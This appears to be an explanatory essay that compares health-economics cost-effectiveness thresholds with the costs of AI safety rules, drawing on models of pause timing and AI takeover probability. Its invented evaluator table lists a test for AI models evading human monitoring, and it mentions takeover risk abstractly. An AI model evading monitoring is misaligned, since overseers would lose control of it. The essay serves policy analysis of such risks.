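Slowing AI development spreads the same advances over more months. This doesn't change the risk that each advance brings, but it prolongs exposure to risks that are present every month. A delay therefore lowers total risk only if the safety knowledge gained in the extra time removes more risk than the longer exposure adds.

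No one knows how much knowledge a month of safety research produces, so Gan works backwards from an example by the AI Futures Project. The group supposed a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover at full speed and about 40 per cent under its risk limit. Gan treats the risk limit as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to reduce the risk that much, each month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent share of computing power would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Returns diminish quickly, so putting all computing power into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

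Gan then asks whether a regulator can keep the total danger from three frontier companies below about 5 per cent a month without delaying any advance by more than 12 months. The limit on delay is meant to stop a rival from overtaking. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so the danger has to halve almost six times. With all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

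One way to keep them, if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level, is for the developer to spend a year using all its computing power for safety research, then repeat the original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 per cent of it, and the rest goes to safety. At the lowest productivity where this works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed.

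Customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates that they lose 13 per cent of the services they would have received over five years. The share is small because computing power grows about a thousandfold in that time, so most of the services come late. The loss is 100 per cent over the first two years. If growth slowed, the lost months would make up more of the five-year total.

Customers can lose less if the regulator has evidence that safety research is at least as productive as assumed. The developer then spends 7.5 months on safety alone and gives customers 39 per cent of its computing power during development. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of services over five years, but still lose about half of those in the first two years. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore save them almost 9 per cent of five years of services.

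### Who gives up the computing power

Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources using a similar model. In that model, the regulator caps customers' loss at 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

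Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them, so the first cuts reduce that value least. Keeping 88.5 per cent of the value requires 0.885² of customers' original 45 per cent share of computing power, or 35.2 per cent of the total. Moving the freed computing power to safety raises its share from 5 per cent to 14.8 per cent. Capability research keeps its 50 per cent, and no model is delayed.

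Taking a unit of computing power from capability research cuts the danger by 25 per cent more than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each advance. But it also delays better models and the end of capability research, when its computing power becomes available for other uses. If that computing power can then serve customers, the delay gives up a lot of value, and taking the extra computing power for safety from customers gives up less; otherwise, taking it from capability research gives up less.

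The answer also depends on the developer's starting point. Gan calculates that it changes in favour of capability research once that research uses more than about 64 per cent of computing power. Gan reads one frontier lab's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73 per cent of its computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers.

Safety research is also worth more when done early, because the knowledge protects against more of the later danger. If customers fund it and most of it happens early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent within the 11.5 per cent cap. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one percentage point more.

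Both papers measure services the same way, so an appraiser can compare their policies. The table assumes Gan's fitted estimate of how productive safety research is.

| Policy | Five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% |
| Customers fund extra safety research, mostly early | 0.4% | 51% |
| 7.5 months of safety research before development | 4.1% | 8% |
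| 12 months of safety research first, then all spare power on safety | 13% | 2% |

If each policy is compared with the one that gives up the next fewest services, as in a health appraisal, the loss per percentage point of risk removed rises quickly. The first step gives up about 0.015 per cent of five-year services for each point, the second about 0.09 per cent, and the last about 1.5 per cent, roughly a hundred times as much as the first. The last step may still be worth taking, since it also protects against the possibility that safety research works less well than assumed.

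### The probabilities are assumptions

None of these percentages is a forecast. The AI Futures Project offered 75 and 40 per cent "for the sake of example", and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match them. The finding that safety research works well therefore follows largely from the model's assumptions. The model adds the consequences of those guesses, such as how long the knowledge takes to produce and who bears the burden of producing it.

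Gan also cites lower guesses. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers had medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the same cap on lost services cuts it to 14 per cent.

The starting probability also affects whether safety leaves customers worse off on balance. Gan counts lost services without adjusting for the chance that a catastrophe ends them. A rough adjustment is to count only services in outcomes where people keep control. If the full-speed risk is 75 per cent, full speed delivers about a quarter of its five-year services and the most cautious policy in the table delivers about 85 per cent, so customers gain from caution. If the full-speed risk is 5 per cent, full speed delivers 95 per cent and the cautious policy only about 87 per cent. At that level of risk, the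 case for the cautious policy depends on the lives and the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

### When waiting raises the risk

A delay can do harm if nobody learns anything from it. Gan tests versions of the AI Futures Project's options on the assumption that safety research produces no knowledge. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models stay in use for longer while capability slowly increases. Restricting research to older models, with a 21-month lag, raises it by 16.8 points, because the lag slows development most towards the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

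Even when safety research works, a late pause can do more harm than good. At the start of the takeoff period, a month's pause at the usual safety share removes about 0.119 from the total danger and adds only 0.002 through exposure to the current model. By month 16 of 18, another month's pause adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is more dangerous and less danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

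Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) mainly considers the interests of people alive today, for whom waiting is also dangerous. About 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligent AI that remained under control might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom compares building one to having a risky operation for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. The AI Futures Project also thinks time is worth most late in the takeoff period, when AI systems could help with safety research.

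In Gan's model, pausing early is best unless two conditions both hold. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, pausing immediately is still best. If half of early knowledge stops being useful for later models, the best time to start the pause is about month 2. If both happen, the best time is around month 9, and a 12-month pause starting then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether methods developed on today's models will still work on much stronger ones, which researchers could start testing now.

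A pause can also lead to a rush afterwards, because computing power keeps growing while the developer waits. In Gan's model, this faster progress means that even an otherwise useless 12-month pause at the start slightly lowers the risk, by 4.7 points, because the developer spends less time at each dangerous level. But that result assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If faster advances are more dangerous, catching up could cancel or reverse the gain.

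The most common objection to delay concerns rivals. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position, but is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed as risks change. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei also points to domestic competition, describing Anthropic's six-week delay as very substantial because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

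The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. It argues that much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, so China would slow down too. The United States could also speed up again if China came close. If it raced ahead with weak security, China could steal the same capabilities, in which case slowing down while improving security might even widen the lead. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

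These replies depend on the estimate of a one-year lead, which is a judgement. In Gan's model, the 12-month limit on delay gives safety research 30 months to produce 17 months' worth of knowledge. If the real lead is four months, safety research has only 22 months, and the lowest productivity at which any policy could keep both promises rises from 0.57 to 0.78 times the assumed level. Gan also treats the rival's progress as fixed, so the model can't show whether China would respond to American restraint by slowing down or by trying harder to take the lead.

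## How health economists estimate the threshold

NICE's old range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which the government raised in 2026, rested on judgement. In its 2007–08 inquiry, the House of Commons health committee objected that the range had no empirical basis and no direct link to the NHS budget (quoted in Karlsberg Schaffer, Sussex and colleagues, 2016, *Opportunity costs and local health service spending decisions*). The range also differed from the level that local NHS bodies applied to treatments NICE had not assessed.

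One way to replace judgement with evidence is to look for the services at the margin. The threshold should lie between the least cost-effective treatment the NHS still provides and the most cost-effective one it does not yet provide. Van Baal, Perry-Duxbury and colleagues (2018) point out in *A cost-effectiveness threshold based on the marginal returns of cardiovascular hospital spending* that the cost per QALY of many displaced services is unknown, even where researchers can identify those services. When researchers tried this approach with Scottish health boards' spending plans, they found that the cost per QALY of services near the margin varied very widely.

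Most recent estimates therefore ignore individual services and ask how much health a whole system gains or loses when its spending changes.

### From local spending to a cost per QALY

The best-known estimate comes from *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (Claxton, Martin and colleagues, 2015). In 2008, 152 local bodies controlled nearly all NHS spending in England, and their accounts divided it into 23 programmes, such as cancer and mental health. For 11 of these, the team could link spending to deaths.

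Health economists first compared areas with similar needs to estimate how much local bodies' spending on each programme rises when their total budget rises by 1 per cent. They then estimated how far a 1 per cent rise in a programme's spending reduces the years of life lost to the diseases it covers, a measure that gives more weight to deaths at younger ages.

The second estimate is harder because the NHS gives more money to areas with sicker people. A simple comparison could find more deaths where spending is higher and make healthcare look useless. Economists avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, a characteristic of an area that affects spending but affects deaths only through spending. If areas with that characteristic spend more and have fewer deaths, the spending is the likely cause. The English team used social and economic measures from the census. *Estimating the marginal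 cost of a life year*, a Swedish study, reports that an Australian team used the share of people who provide unpaid care.

It is hard to be sure that an instrument affects deaths only through spending. For example, unpaid care from relatives might keep people alive directly. Claxton and colleagues report that their instruments passed the relevant tests but acknowledge that some doubt remains. Most of the uncertainty in their estimates of the effect on deaths came from doubts about the instruments and the choice of model.

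Converting prevented deaths into QALYs takes more assumptions. The team assumed that people whose deaths the spending prevents then have the average risk of dying for their age and sex, which gives them about 4.5 more years of life. They then adjusted those years for the usual quality of life at each age. The NHS did not routinely measure quality of life among patients who would have survived anyway, so the team assumed that spending reduces illness in the same proportion as it reduces deaths. For the 12 programmes without usable death data, they applied the average effect from the other 11.

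For a single programme, the calculation is:

**QALYs gained = rise in total budget × response of programme spending × response of deaths × QALYs lost to the disease each year**

Zamora and Towse (2023), in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, reconstruct the estimate for cancer, using a later study by the same group. An extra £10 million raises the NHS budget by about 0.0106 per cent. Cancer spending rises by 1.027 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the total budget, and years of life lost to cancer fall by 0.361 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in cancer spending. Patients lose about 1.07 million QALYs a year to cancer, so reducing that loss in the same proportion gains about 42 QALYs. Cancer's share of the £10 million is £663,000, or roughly £16,000 per QALY. Across all 23 programmes, the £10 million gains 694 QALYs, or one for every £14,410.

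The method can also estimate who loses when NICE approves a drug. Claxton and colleagues applied it to Lucentis, a treatment for an eye disease caused by diabetes, at its price before the manufacturer's discount. The drug would have raised NHS costs by up to £80 million a year and displaced 6,184 QALYs. The losses would have included 411 extra deaths, mostly from heart, lung, digestive and cancer conditions. But about 80 per cent of the lost QALYs would have come from people living in worse health, which the team inferred from deaths rather than measured.

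### Why the estimate fell from £18,317 to £12,936

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2013) published a draft two years before the final report, with the same title and a central estimate of £18,317 per QALY. The final estimate was £12,936, although both estimates used 2008 spending data.

The difference comes mainly from how the two versions handled a shortfall in the spending estimates. With only 152 areas to compare, the team had to estimate each programme separately, and when the total budget rose by £1, estimated spending on the 23 programmes rose by only about 72p. The draft did not correct this, while the final version raised every programme's share by 38 per cent to close the gap. More spending on each programme means more health gained from the same budget increase, so the cost per QALY falls.

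The correction is reasonable, since leaving the gap alone assumes that more than a quarter of any extra money buys no health. But nobody observed where the missing money went, and the assumption about it changed the estimated threshold by more than £5,000. It also raised the estimated probability that the threshold was below £20,000 from 64 to 89 per cent.

Later studies by members of the group gave lower or similar figures. Two of them, both covering 2003 to 2013, estimated £5,000 to £15,000 and £5,000 to £10,000 per QALY. The English studies convert deaths to QALYs using the same assumptions, so an error in those assumptions would affect all of them. This makes their agreement, which Vallejo-Torres and colleagues call remarkable, weaker evidence than it looks.

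Claxton and colleagues argue that NICE should use a figure even lower than their central estimate. Areas that received less than their target share of the NHS budget lost more health per pound than areas that received more. New treatments usually put pressure on budgets, so the spending they displace probably resembles spending in the areas below their target.

The other reason is that a threshold set too high does more damage than one set equally far too low. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be £10,000 or £30,000. At the average of £20,000, a £60,000 treatment would displace three QALYs. But it would displace six if the true figure is £10,000 and two if it is £30,000, an average of four. The threshold that gives this expected loss is £15,000.

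### How much the assumptions matter

The 89 per cent probability covers only the margin of error in the estimated effects on deaths. It doesn't account for possible errors in the assumptions used to convert those effects into QALYs. Zamora and Towse tested several of these assumptions.

| Change in assumption | Original estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Health effects last as long as the disease, instead of one year | £12,936 | £2,018 |
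| People whose deaths are prevented live 2 more years, instead of 4.5 | £12,936 | £29,314 |
| A different rule for programmes without death data | £14,410 | £15,985 |
| No separate quality-of-life gains in respiratory disease | £14,410 | £19,960 |
| Spending improves quality of life half as well as it prevents deaths | £14,410 | £22,497 |
| Spending improves quality of life only by preventing deaths | £14,410 | £51,546 |

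The first two rows are Claxton and colleagues' own published lower and upper bounds. Zamora and Towse accept that the last row is unrealistic, but it shows how much the result depends on quality of life. Of the 694 QALYs that £10 million buys, 500 come from improving the health of people who would have survived anyway.

Zamora and Towse consider it more plausible that spending improves quality of life about half as well as it prevents deaths. NHS bodies had strong targets for reducing deaths and waiting times, and less reason to pursue improvements that nobody measured. An American study assumed that healthcare could affect only 10 per cent of the burden of illness. Zamora and Towse conclude that several plausible sets of assumptions put the threshold between £20,000 and £30,000, inside NICE's old range.

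The York-based group replies that its assumptions are cautious overall. Spending in one year, on prevention for example, can improve health for many years, but the main estimate counts only the first year's improvement. When members of the group asked experts to estimate the missing effects, the experts expected spending to help for longer than a year and to improve quality of life proportionately more than it reduced deaths. Zamora and Towse answer that this leaves out the effects of past spending. If today's spending improves future health, past spending also explains some of today's health, and the model attributes all of that to this year's spending. They also doubt that anyone has enough relevant experience to be an expert on the question.

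Neither side is entirely disinterested. Towse works at the Office of Health Economics, which made similar criticisms in 2013 and receives money from the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. Several members of the York team have done consultancy or research for drug companies. The published central estimates all fall below £20,000, and the assumptions could be wrong in either direction, so a figure below NICE's old range is still the better guess. The 89 per cent probability is too high because it leaves out the largest sources of doubt.

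Estimates for individual diseases are much less stable than the overall estimate, so they give appraisers little basis for setting a separate threshold for each disease. Zamora and Towse compared three English studies and found that a QALY from neurological care cost £5,480 in the first, £256,924 in the second and £2,312 in the third. The figure for cancer fell from about £17,000 to £15,900 and then to £5,700.

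The cost of a QALY also varies from place to place. Hernandez-Villafuerte, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating health system opportunity costs*, found that in most of the disease areas they studied, extra spending reduced deaths proportionately more where death rates were already high. Using their results, Zamora and Towse put the cost of a QALY from cancer care at about £7,900 in places with high cancer death rates and £26,500 in places with low ones. A national threshold averages over these differences, so a drug that improves health overall could still reduce it in some places.

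### Estimates from other countries

Researchers have produced comparable figures for several other countries. The Swedish study reports the Spanish and Australian ones in the table.

| Country | Spending covered | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| England | Whole NHS, 2008 | £12,936 |
| Spain | Regional healthcare | €22,000–€25,000 |
| Australia | Public healthcare | A$28,033 |
| Netherlands | Hospital care for heart and circulatory disease, 1994–2010 | €41,000 |
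| Netherlands | All hospital care, 2012–2014 | €73,600 |

Stadhouders, Koolman and colleagues (2019) report the highest figure, in *The marginal benefits of healthcare spending in the Netherlands*. They divided hospital patients into about 11,000 groups by sex, age and disease, and followed each group's spending and health over three years. Unlike the English team, they had health questionnaires, so they could estimate changes in quality of life more directly. Because dying patients cost more, they subtracted the typical cost of the last year of life. They found that 1 per cent more hospital spending raised QALYs by 0.2 per cent, and gave an uncertainty range of €53,000 to €94,000 per QALY.

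Van Baal and colleagues' figure of €41,000 is well below that range. They compared changes in spending and deaths within age groups over 17 years, and looked only at heart and circulatory disease, where treatment has improved quickly. Their estimate also fell when they combined their data with earlier research, which had produced widely differing results. The English study found that 1 per cent more spending on circulatory disease cut deaths from it by 1.43 per cent, while a review of many studies of total health spending found a fall of only 0.13 per cent. Some of this gap is understandable because much health spending is not meant to prevent deaths, but with a tenfold difference, the choice of method could also have a large effect on the result.

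The Dutch figures may also be higher because they cover only hospitals, where an extra euro may achieve less than in cheaper parts of a health system. Stadhouders and colleagues chose hospitals because they expected new drugs to displace other care there. An appraiser should match the estimate to the budget that will bear the cost.

For poorer countries, the World Health Organization (WHO) suggested that a treatment was cost-effective if each year of healthy life it added cost less than one to three times the country's income per person. Woods, Revill and colleagues (2016), in *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds*, trace this rule to a 2001 commission. The commission relied on what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, so the rule is a willingness-to-pay threshold.

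Woods and colleagues calculated alternatives by adjusting the English estimate for national income:

**Country's threshold = English threshold × (country's income per person ÷ UK income per person)^e**

The exponent e describes how quickly the value people place on reducing their risk of death rises with income. Most of the values used for e, between 1 and 2, came from other research. For a country with a tenth of Britain's income per person, the threshold is a tenth of England's if e is 1 and a hundredth if e is 2. The estimated threshold for Malawi was $3 to $116 per QALY, or 1 to 51 per cent of income per person.

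Even at the top of that range, a programme that passed the WHO test at one times Malawi's income per person could displace about twice as much health as it produced. The 51 per cent is the English threshold as a share of British income, applied to a much poorer country, so these figures are not independent evidence and include any error in the English estimate. The method also assumes that willingness to pay and opportunity cost rise with income at the same rate, which nobody has established.

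### NICE's decisions from 2000 to 2020

The threshold determines whether two decades of NICE's drug recommendations improved the nation's health. *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) studied 183 new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. It took each drug's cost and QALY gain from NICE's documents, and estimated the number of patients from sales data and typical treatment lengths.

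The drugs went to about 19.8 million patients, who gained 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost to the NHS of £75.1 billion. At the health department's figure of £15,000 per QALY, that money would have produced 5 million QALYs elsewhere, so there was a net loss of 1.25 million QALYs.

The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY gained on average, so the result changes sign at that threshold.

| Assumed threshold | QALYs displaced | Net effect |
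|---|---|---|
| £12,936 | 5.8 million | −2.1 million |
| £15,000 | 5.0 million | −1.25 million |
| £20,000 | 3.75 million | About zero |
| £30,000 | 2.5 million | +1.25 million |

Naci and colleagues tested both ends of NICE's old range and found a net gain only at £30,000. Whether NICE's recommendations appear to have helped or harmed patients overall therefore depends on how economists convert deaths into QALYs.

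The findings for particular types of drug depend less on the threshold. Cancer drugs cost £22.7 billion and gained 0.64 million QALYs, or about £35,000 each, so they displaced more health than they produced even at the top of NICE's old threshold range. Drugs for infections produced a net health gain at a threshold of £15,000 per QALY. The median price NICE accepted rose from about £21,500 per QALY in 2000–04 to £28,600 in 2015–20.

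The strongest objection is that the researchers did not observe any cut in other care. In AHE Blog's *There is no evidence that NICE approvals cause harm* (2025), Chris Sampson of the Office of Health Economics points out that they observed NICE's approvals and the use of the drugs, then assumed that local bodies reduced other spending by the full cost of each drug, at the price NICE considered. The £15,000 figure comes from differences in total spending between regions, not from tracking what happened after an approval. Naci told Euronews (2024) that the team had estimated the total effect without linking the lost QALYs to any specific care.

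Sampson is right that this doesn't show that NICE's approvals caused harm. They may still have done so, because the £75.1 billion could not be spent on anything else. Sampson also argues that NICE's old range had more evidence behind it than £15,000, because it came from the prices NICE had accepted before. But past approvals show what NICE was willing to pay, not how much health the money would have bought elsewhere.

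### What health managers do when costs rise

Karlsberg Schaffer and colleagues looked for displacement directly by interviewing managers who had to find the money. They asked ten finance and medical directors from the seven health boards that run the NHS in Wales about the period from October 2010 to March 2013. The boards had the same three-month deadline as local bodies in England, and their funding per person was falling by about 1 per cent a year.

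None of the directors could name a service that their board had cut to pay for a particular NICE recommendation. Most boards tried to predict the coming year's recommendations, and five of the seven set money aside for them. All seven looked for savings, such as replacing branded medicines with cheaper generics, using fewer agency staff or treating patients without an overnight stay. Three introduced some treatments gradually. For one expensive eye drug, the Welsh government paid part of the cost.

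Still, several answers describe the losses that the theory predicts. One board couldn't afford an antibiotic that could reduce hospital infections, and its finance director saw a strong link between this and the combined cost of NICE's recommendations. Another finance director said that staffing cuts could lengthen waiting lists. A contingency fund also has an opportunity cost, because a board that sets money aside in April can't spend it on care. The loss comes earlier, when the board plans its budget, and nobody connects it to the drug that later uses the money.

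The reason for the savings matters for the threshold. If a board would have switched to generic medicines anyway, the money could have paid for other care, and the full opportunity cost remains. If the board found the saving only because of pressure from a new drug, patients lose little or nothing. The interviews can't show which case applies. Estimates in the style of Claxton and colleagues partly allow for the second case, because an area that copes with a tighter budget by becoming more efficient will have fewer extra deaths, which raises the estimated threshold.

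Government rescue money is a bigger problem for the theory, because schools or social care may then bear the loss. The interviews cover only ten senior managers, who may not have known about every ward or clinic cut, but are good evidence that the boards' budgets were less fixed than the theory assumes. They also show that most boards had no formal method for deciding which services were worth keeping. So even where a new drug displaces other care, there is no reason to expect that care to be the least valuable.

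### What an estimate needs

Researchers could produce these estimates for England because the country had already collected the data for other reasons. They needed to know how much each area spent on each kind of disease each year, along with an outcome measured the same way everywhere. Death registers provided that outcome. The NHS had no equivalent for quality of life, so for that part the estimates depended on assumptions that could double the result.

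The areas also had to differ in how much they spent per person, for reasons other than how ill their residents were. Even 152 areas, far more than the handful of frontier AI developers, were too few to estimate all the programmes together, which caused the gap that moved the result from £18,317 to £12,936.

Researchers can also lose the data they need to update an estimate. The English team designed its method so that others could update the threshold regularly from routine records. But reforms that Parliament passed in 2012 moved much NHS spending to central bodies, and researchers can no longer match that money to the areas where patients live and die.

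## What threshold could apply to AI safety requirements

AI developers' compliance spending has no opportunity cost threshold like the NHS's, because no fixed budget determines what that spending displaces. If a law makes a developer pay $10 million for testing, the money may come from investors, customers, advertising or research, and the public loses something different in each case.

The rule's other two conditions, a common unit of benefit and small decisions, hold for only some AI requirements. A centre that tests models for dangerous abilities can roughly compare one test with another, since all its tests aim to prevent serious harm. Adding one test for one model is also a small change, but imposing a waiting period on every frontier model isn't. A threshold that suited the mildest policy in Gan's model would be badly wrong for the strictest.

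### Evaluator-weeks

The supply of some resources, most clearly people who can test frontier models, is close to fixed for a year or two. A true opportunity cost threshold is conceivable for these people's time. It would be the risk reduction per evaluator-week from the least useful test they now run.

In this invented example, a government testing centre has 200 evaluator-weeks this year and runs four tests. The expected deaths a test prevents equal the amount by which it reduces the chance of a disaster, multiplied by the number of people the disaster would kill.

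| Test | Evaluator-weeks | Expected deaths prevented | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 40 | 80 | 2.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Evading human monitoring | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Manipulating users | 50 | 20 | 0.4 |

The threshold is 0.4 expected deaths prevented per evaluator-week. If a legislature adds a test that takes 30 evaluator-weeks, the centre has to take those weeks from the manipulation test, which could be expected to prevent 12 deaths in that time. The new test is worth adding only if it is expected to prevent more than 12.

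That assumes the centre is free to cut its least useful test. Suppose the law already requires the other three tests, and the centre runs the monitoring test voluntarily. The 30 weeks then come from the monitoring test, which prevents one death per week, so the new test prevents 15 deaths but displaces work that would have prevented 30. The relevant threshold is the value of the work the evaluators will actually drop, and a mandate tends to displace work that no law requires. In AI safety this is often exploratory work, such as looking for dangers nobody has thought of.

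Making companies pay for evaluators doesn't remove the opportunity cost. If developers must hire independent testers and few exist, salaries rise and people leave the public centre, the universities or the developers' own safety teams. Even with enough money, safety work shrinks elsewhere, probably in an area the appraiser isn't examining.

Developers can buy more computing power fairly easily, so a required test may take chips from a commercial use and displace no safety work. This would change under the AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve a quarter of developers' computing power for safety research. The reserved share would be a fixed budget, like the NHS's, so a required test that drew on it would have to reduce risk by more than the least useful safety experiment, which it would displace.

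An evaluator-week threshold can't determine how many evaluators there should be. If a week of an evaluator's time costs $10,000, the manipulation test in the example prevents a death for $25,000, which is far less than American regulators will pay. The sensible response is to train more evaluators. As they arrive, the centre can run tests it had no time for before, and the threshold falls.

Nobody has measured any of these rates. A centre could start by recording how many serious failings each test finds per evaluator-week. However, this would favour tests that find many minor faults over tests for rare dangers, which usually find nothing.

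### What people would pay to avoid a death

For costs that fall on companies and their customers, American regulators already use the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation puts at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* explains the idea with 10,000 people who each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. If each person would pay $900 to remove the risk, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

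*Rethinking the Value of Life*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, gives an example based on wages in which a worker wants at least $100 to accept an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death. This implies a value of $10 million per statistical life. The department's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen by 56 per cent since then because the department adjusts the old estimate for prices and incomes.

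The $14.2 million value of a statistical life is a willingness-to-pay threshold, but it also measures opportunity cost when the people who bear a rule's cost can buy safety themselves. *The Value of a Statistical Life*, by Kniesner and Viscusi, describes it both as what the population would pay for less risk and as the marginal cost of making things safer. People who can buy safety, through a safer car or job, keep buying it until a little more costs as much as it is worth to them. If a rule then takes $14.2 million from the same people, they give up other things they valued at $14.2 million, so the rule has to prevent at least one expected death to make up for it.

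AI safety rules fit this only loosely. Customers and shareholders of a few companies would pay, but the rules would also protect people who never use the product, including people in other countries. The figure also describes small changes in small risks, so applying it to a catastrophe requires further assumptions.

### The income loss that costs a life

Some economists compare the deaths a rule prevents with the deaths it causes by making people poorer. Poorer people spend less on things that keep them alive, such as healthcare or a safer home, so an expensive enough rule causes more deaths than it prevents. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, calls this comparison health-health analysis.

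*Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) puts the break-even point, above which a rule causes more deaths than it prevents, at $99.3 million per life saved. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) raises it to $108.5 million for 2019, with a range from $83.1 million to $133.8 million. To illustrate how a figure of this size arises, suppose people spend ten cents of each extra dollar on their own health and safety, and every $10 million spent this way prevents one death. A rule that costs them $100 million then cuts that spending by $10 million, and one more person dies. Both published figures are about ten times the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for the corresponding year.

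Earlier estimates of the regulatory cost that leads to one death were much lower than $108.5 million. Ralph Keeney published one in 1990, and in 1999 Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi put the figure at about $15 million. The effect is hard to measure because illness also makes people poor, so simply comparing rich and poor people exaggerates how much money improves health. A rule that costs $1 billion would cause about 67 deaths at $15 million per death and about nine at $108.5 million.

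The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question* applies the method to AI regulation, assuming that every $75 million of lost income causes one death. The institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for less regulation, imagines a rule that costs $1 billion today and saves 50 lives after five years. The cost would cause about 13 deaths, so after five years the rule appears to save more lives than it takes. But the institute also assumes that $750 million of the cost would otherwise have gone into investments growing at 7 per cent a year, while the income loss that causes one death rises by 2 per cent a year. It concludes that after about ten years the growing loss cancels out all the lives saved.

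The arithmetic doesn't support that date. After ten years, the lost investment and consumption total about $1.7 billion and the income loss per death is about $91 million, which gives 19 deaths. The total doesn't reach 50 until about year 33. The essay also rightly notes that many AI rules aren't meant to save lives, so a threshold in lives is useless for judging them.

Safety spending can also cause deaths directly, through the work it pays for. In 1994, Viscusi and Zeckhauser gave the example of cleaning up a toxic waste site, which can take thousands of hours of work with heavy machinery and expose workers to chemicals and traffic. Auditing a model is office work, so this effect should be tiny for most AI rules.

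The income-loss figure is a real opportunity cost threshold, because it subtracts lives lost from lives saved. Its weakness is that it ignores most of the money people lose. In the round-number example, 90 cents of every dollar lost has no effect on the result, so a rule could cost $90 million per life saved and pass, even though the people paying for it would much rather have kept the money. The threshold can identify rules that cause more deaths than they prevent, but passing it is not a reason to adopt a rule.

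### Caps on the total cost of rules

President Trump's Executive Order 14192 comes closest to fixing a budget for compliance spending. It tells federal agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one and to keep the cost of new rules within an allowance. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total had to be well below zero. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions, 129 for each regulatory one, and savings of $211.8 billion. (OIRA is the White House office that reviews federal rules.)

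A cap on total regulatory costs would create a threshold if it limited what agencies could do. To introduce an AI rule that cost $200 million a year, the government would have to remove other rules that cost as much, and the opportunity cost would be the lost benefits of those rules. The threshold would be the lowest benefit per dollar among the rules still in force.

OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* compares only costs with cost savings, so it leaves out the benefits lost when a rule is repealed. An agency gets the same credit for repealing a pointless paperwork requirement as for repealing a rule that prevents 20 deaths a year, if both cost companies the same amount.

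The accounting also assumes that a rule lasts for ever unless the agency gives a credible reason to think otherwise. At the order's 7 per cent discount rate, the cost of a rule that costs $200 million a year has a present value of $2.9 billion. If Congress replaced the rule after five years, which is quite likely for AI, the true cost would be about $0.8 billion. The accounting spreads one-off costs over all future years, so OIRA would record a single $16 billion loss from a delayed release as about $1.1 billion a year, if it counted losses to users at all.

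The cap is far from binding for the government as a whole. The American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* counted 70 deregulatory rules in 2026, saving $1.1 trillion, against 13 regulatory rules costing $45.9 billion. The size of these savings is open to question. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) examines whether the 2025 total reflects real deregulation or just housekeeping. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* counted only significant rules published in the first half of 2026 and found 59 deregulatory and 28 regulatory, a ratio of about two to one.

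The cap could still be tight for AI because each agency gets its own allowance, as OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* explains. A new AI regulator would have no old rules to repeal. Unless it could borrow savings from another agency, it might have to reject a cheap and useful safety rule because it couldn't offset the cost.

### How nuclear regulators decide what is worth doing

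Nuclear regulators have long had to decide how much to spend on preventing rare, severe accidents. British operators must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the legal principle of gross disproportion, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

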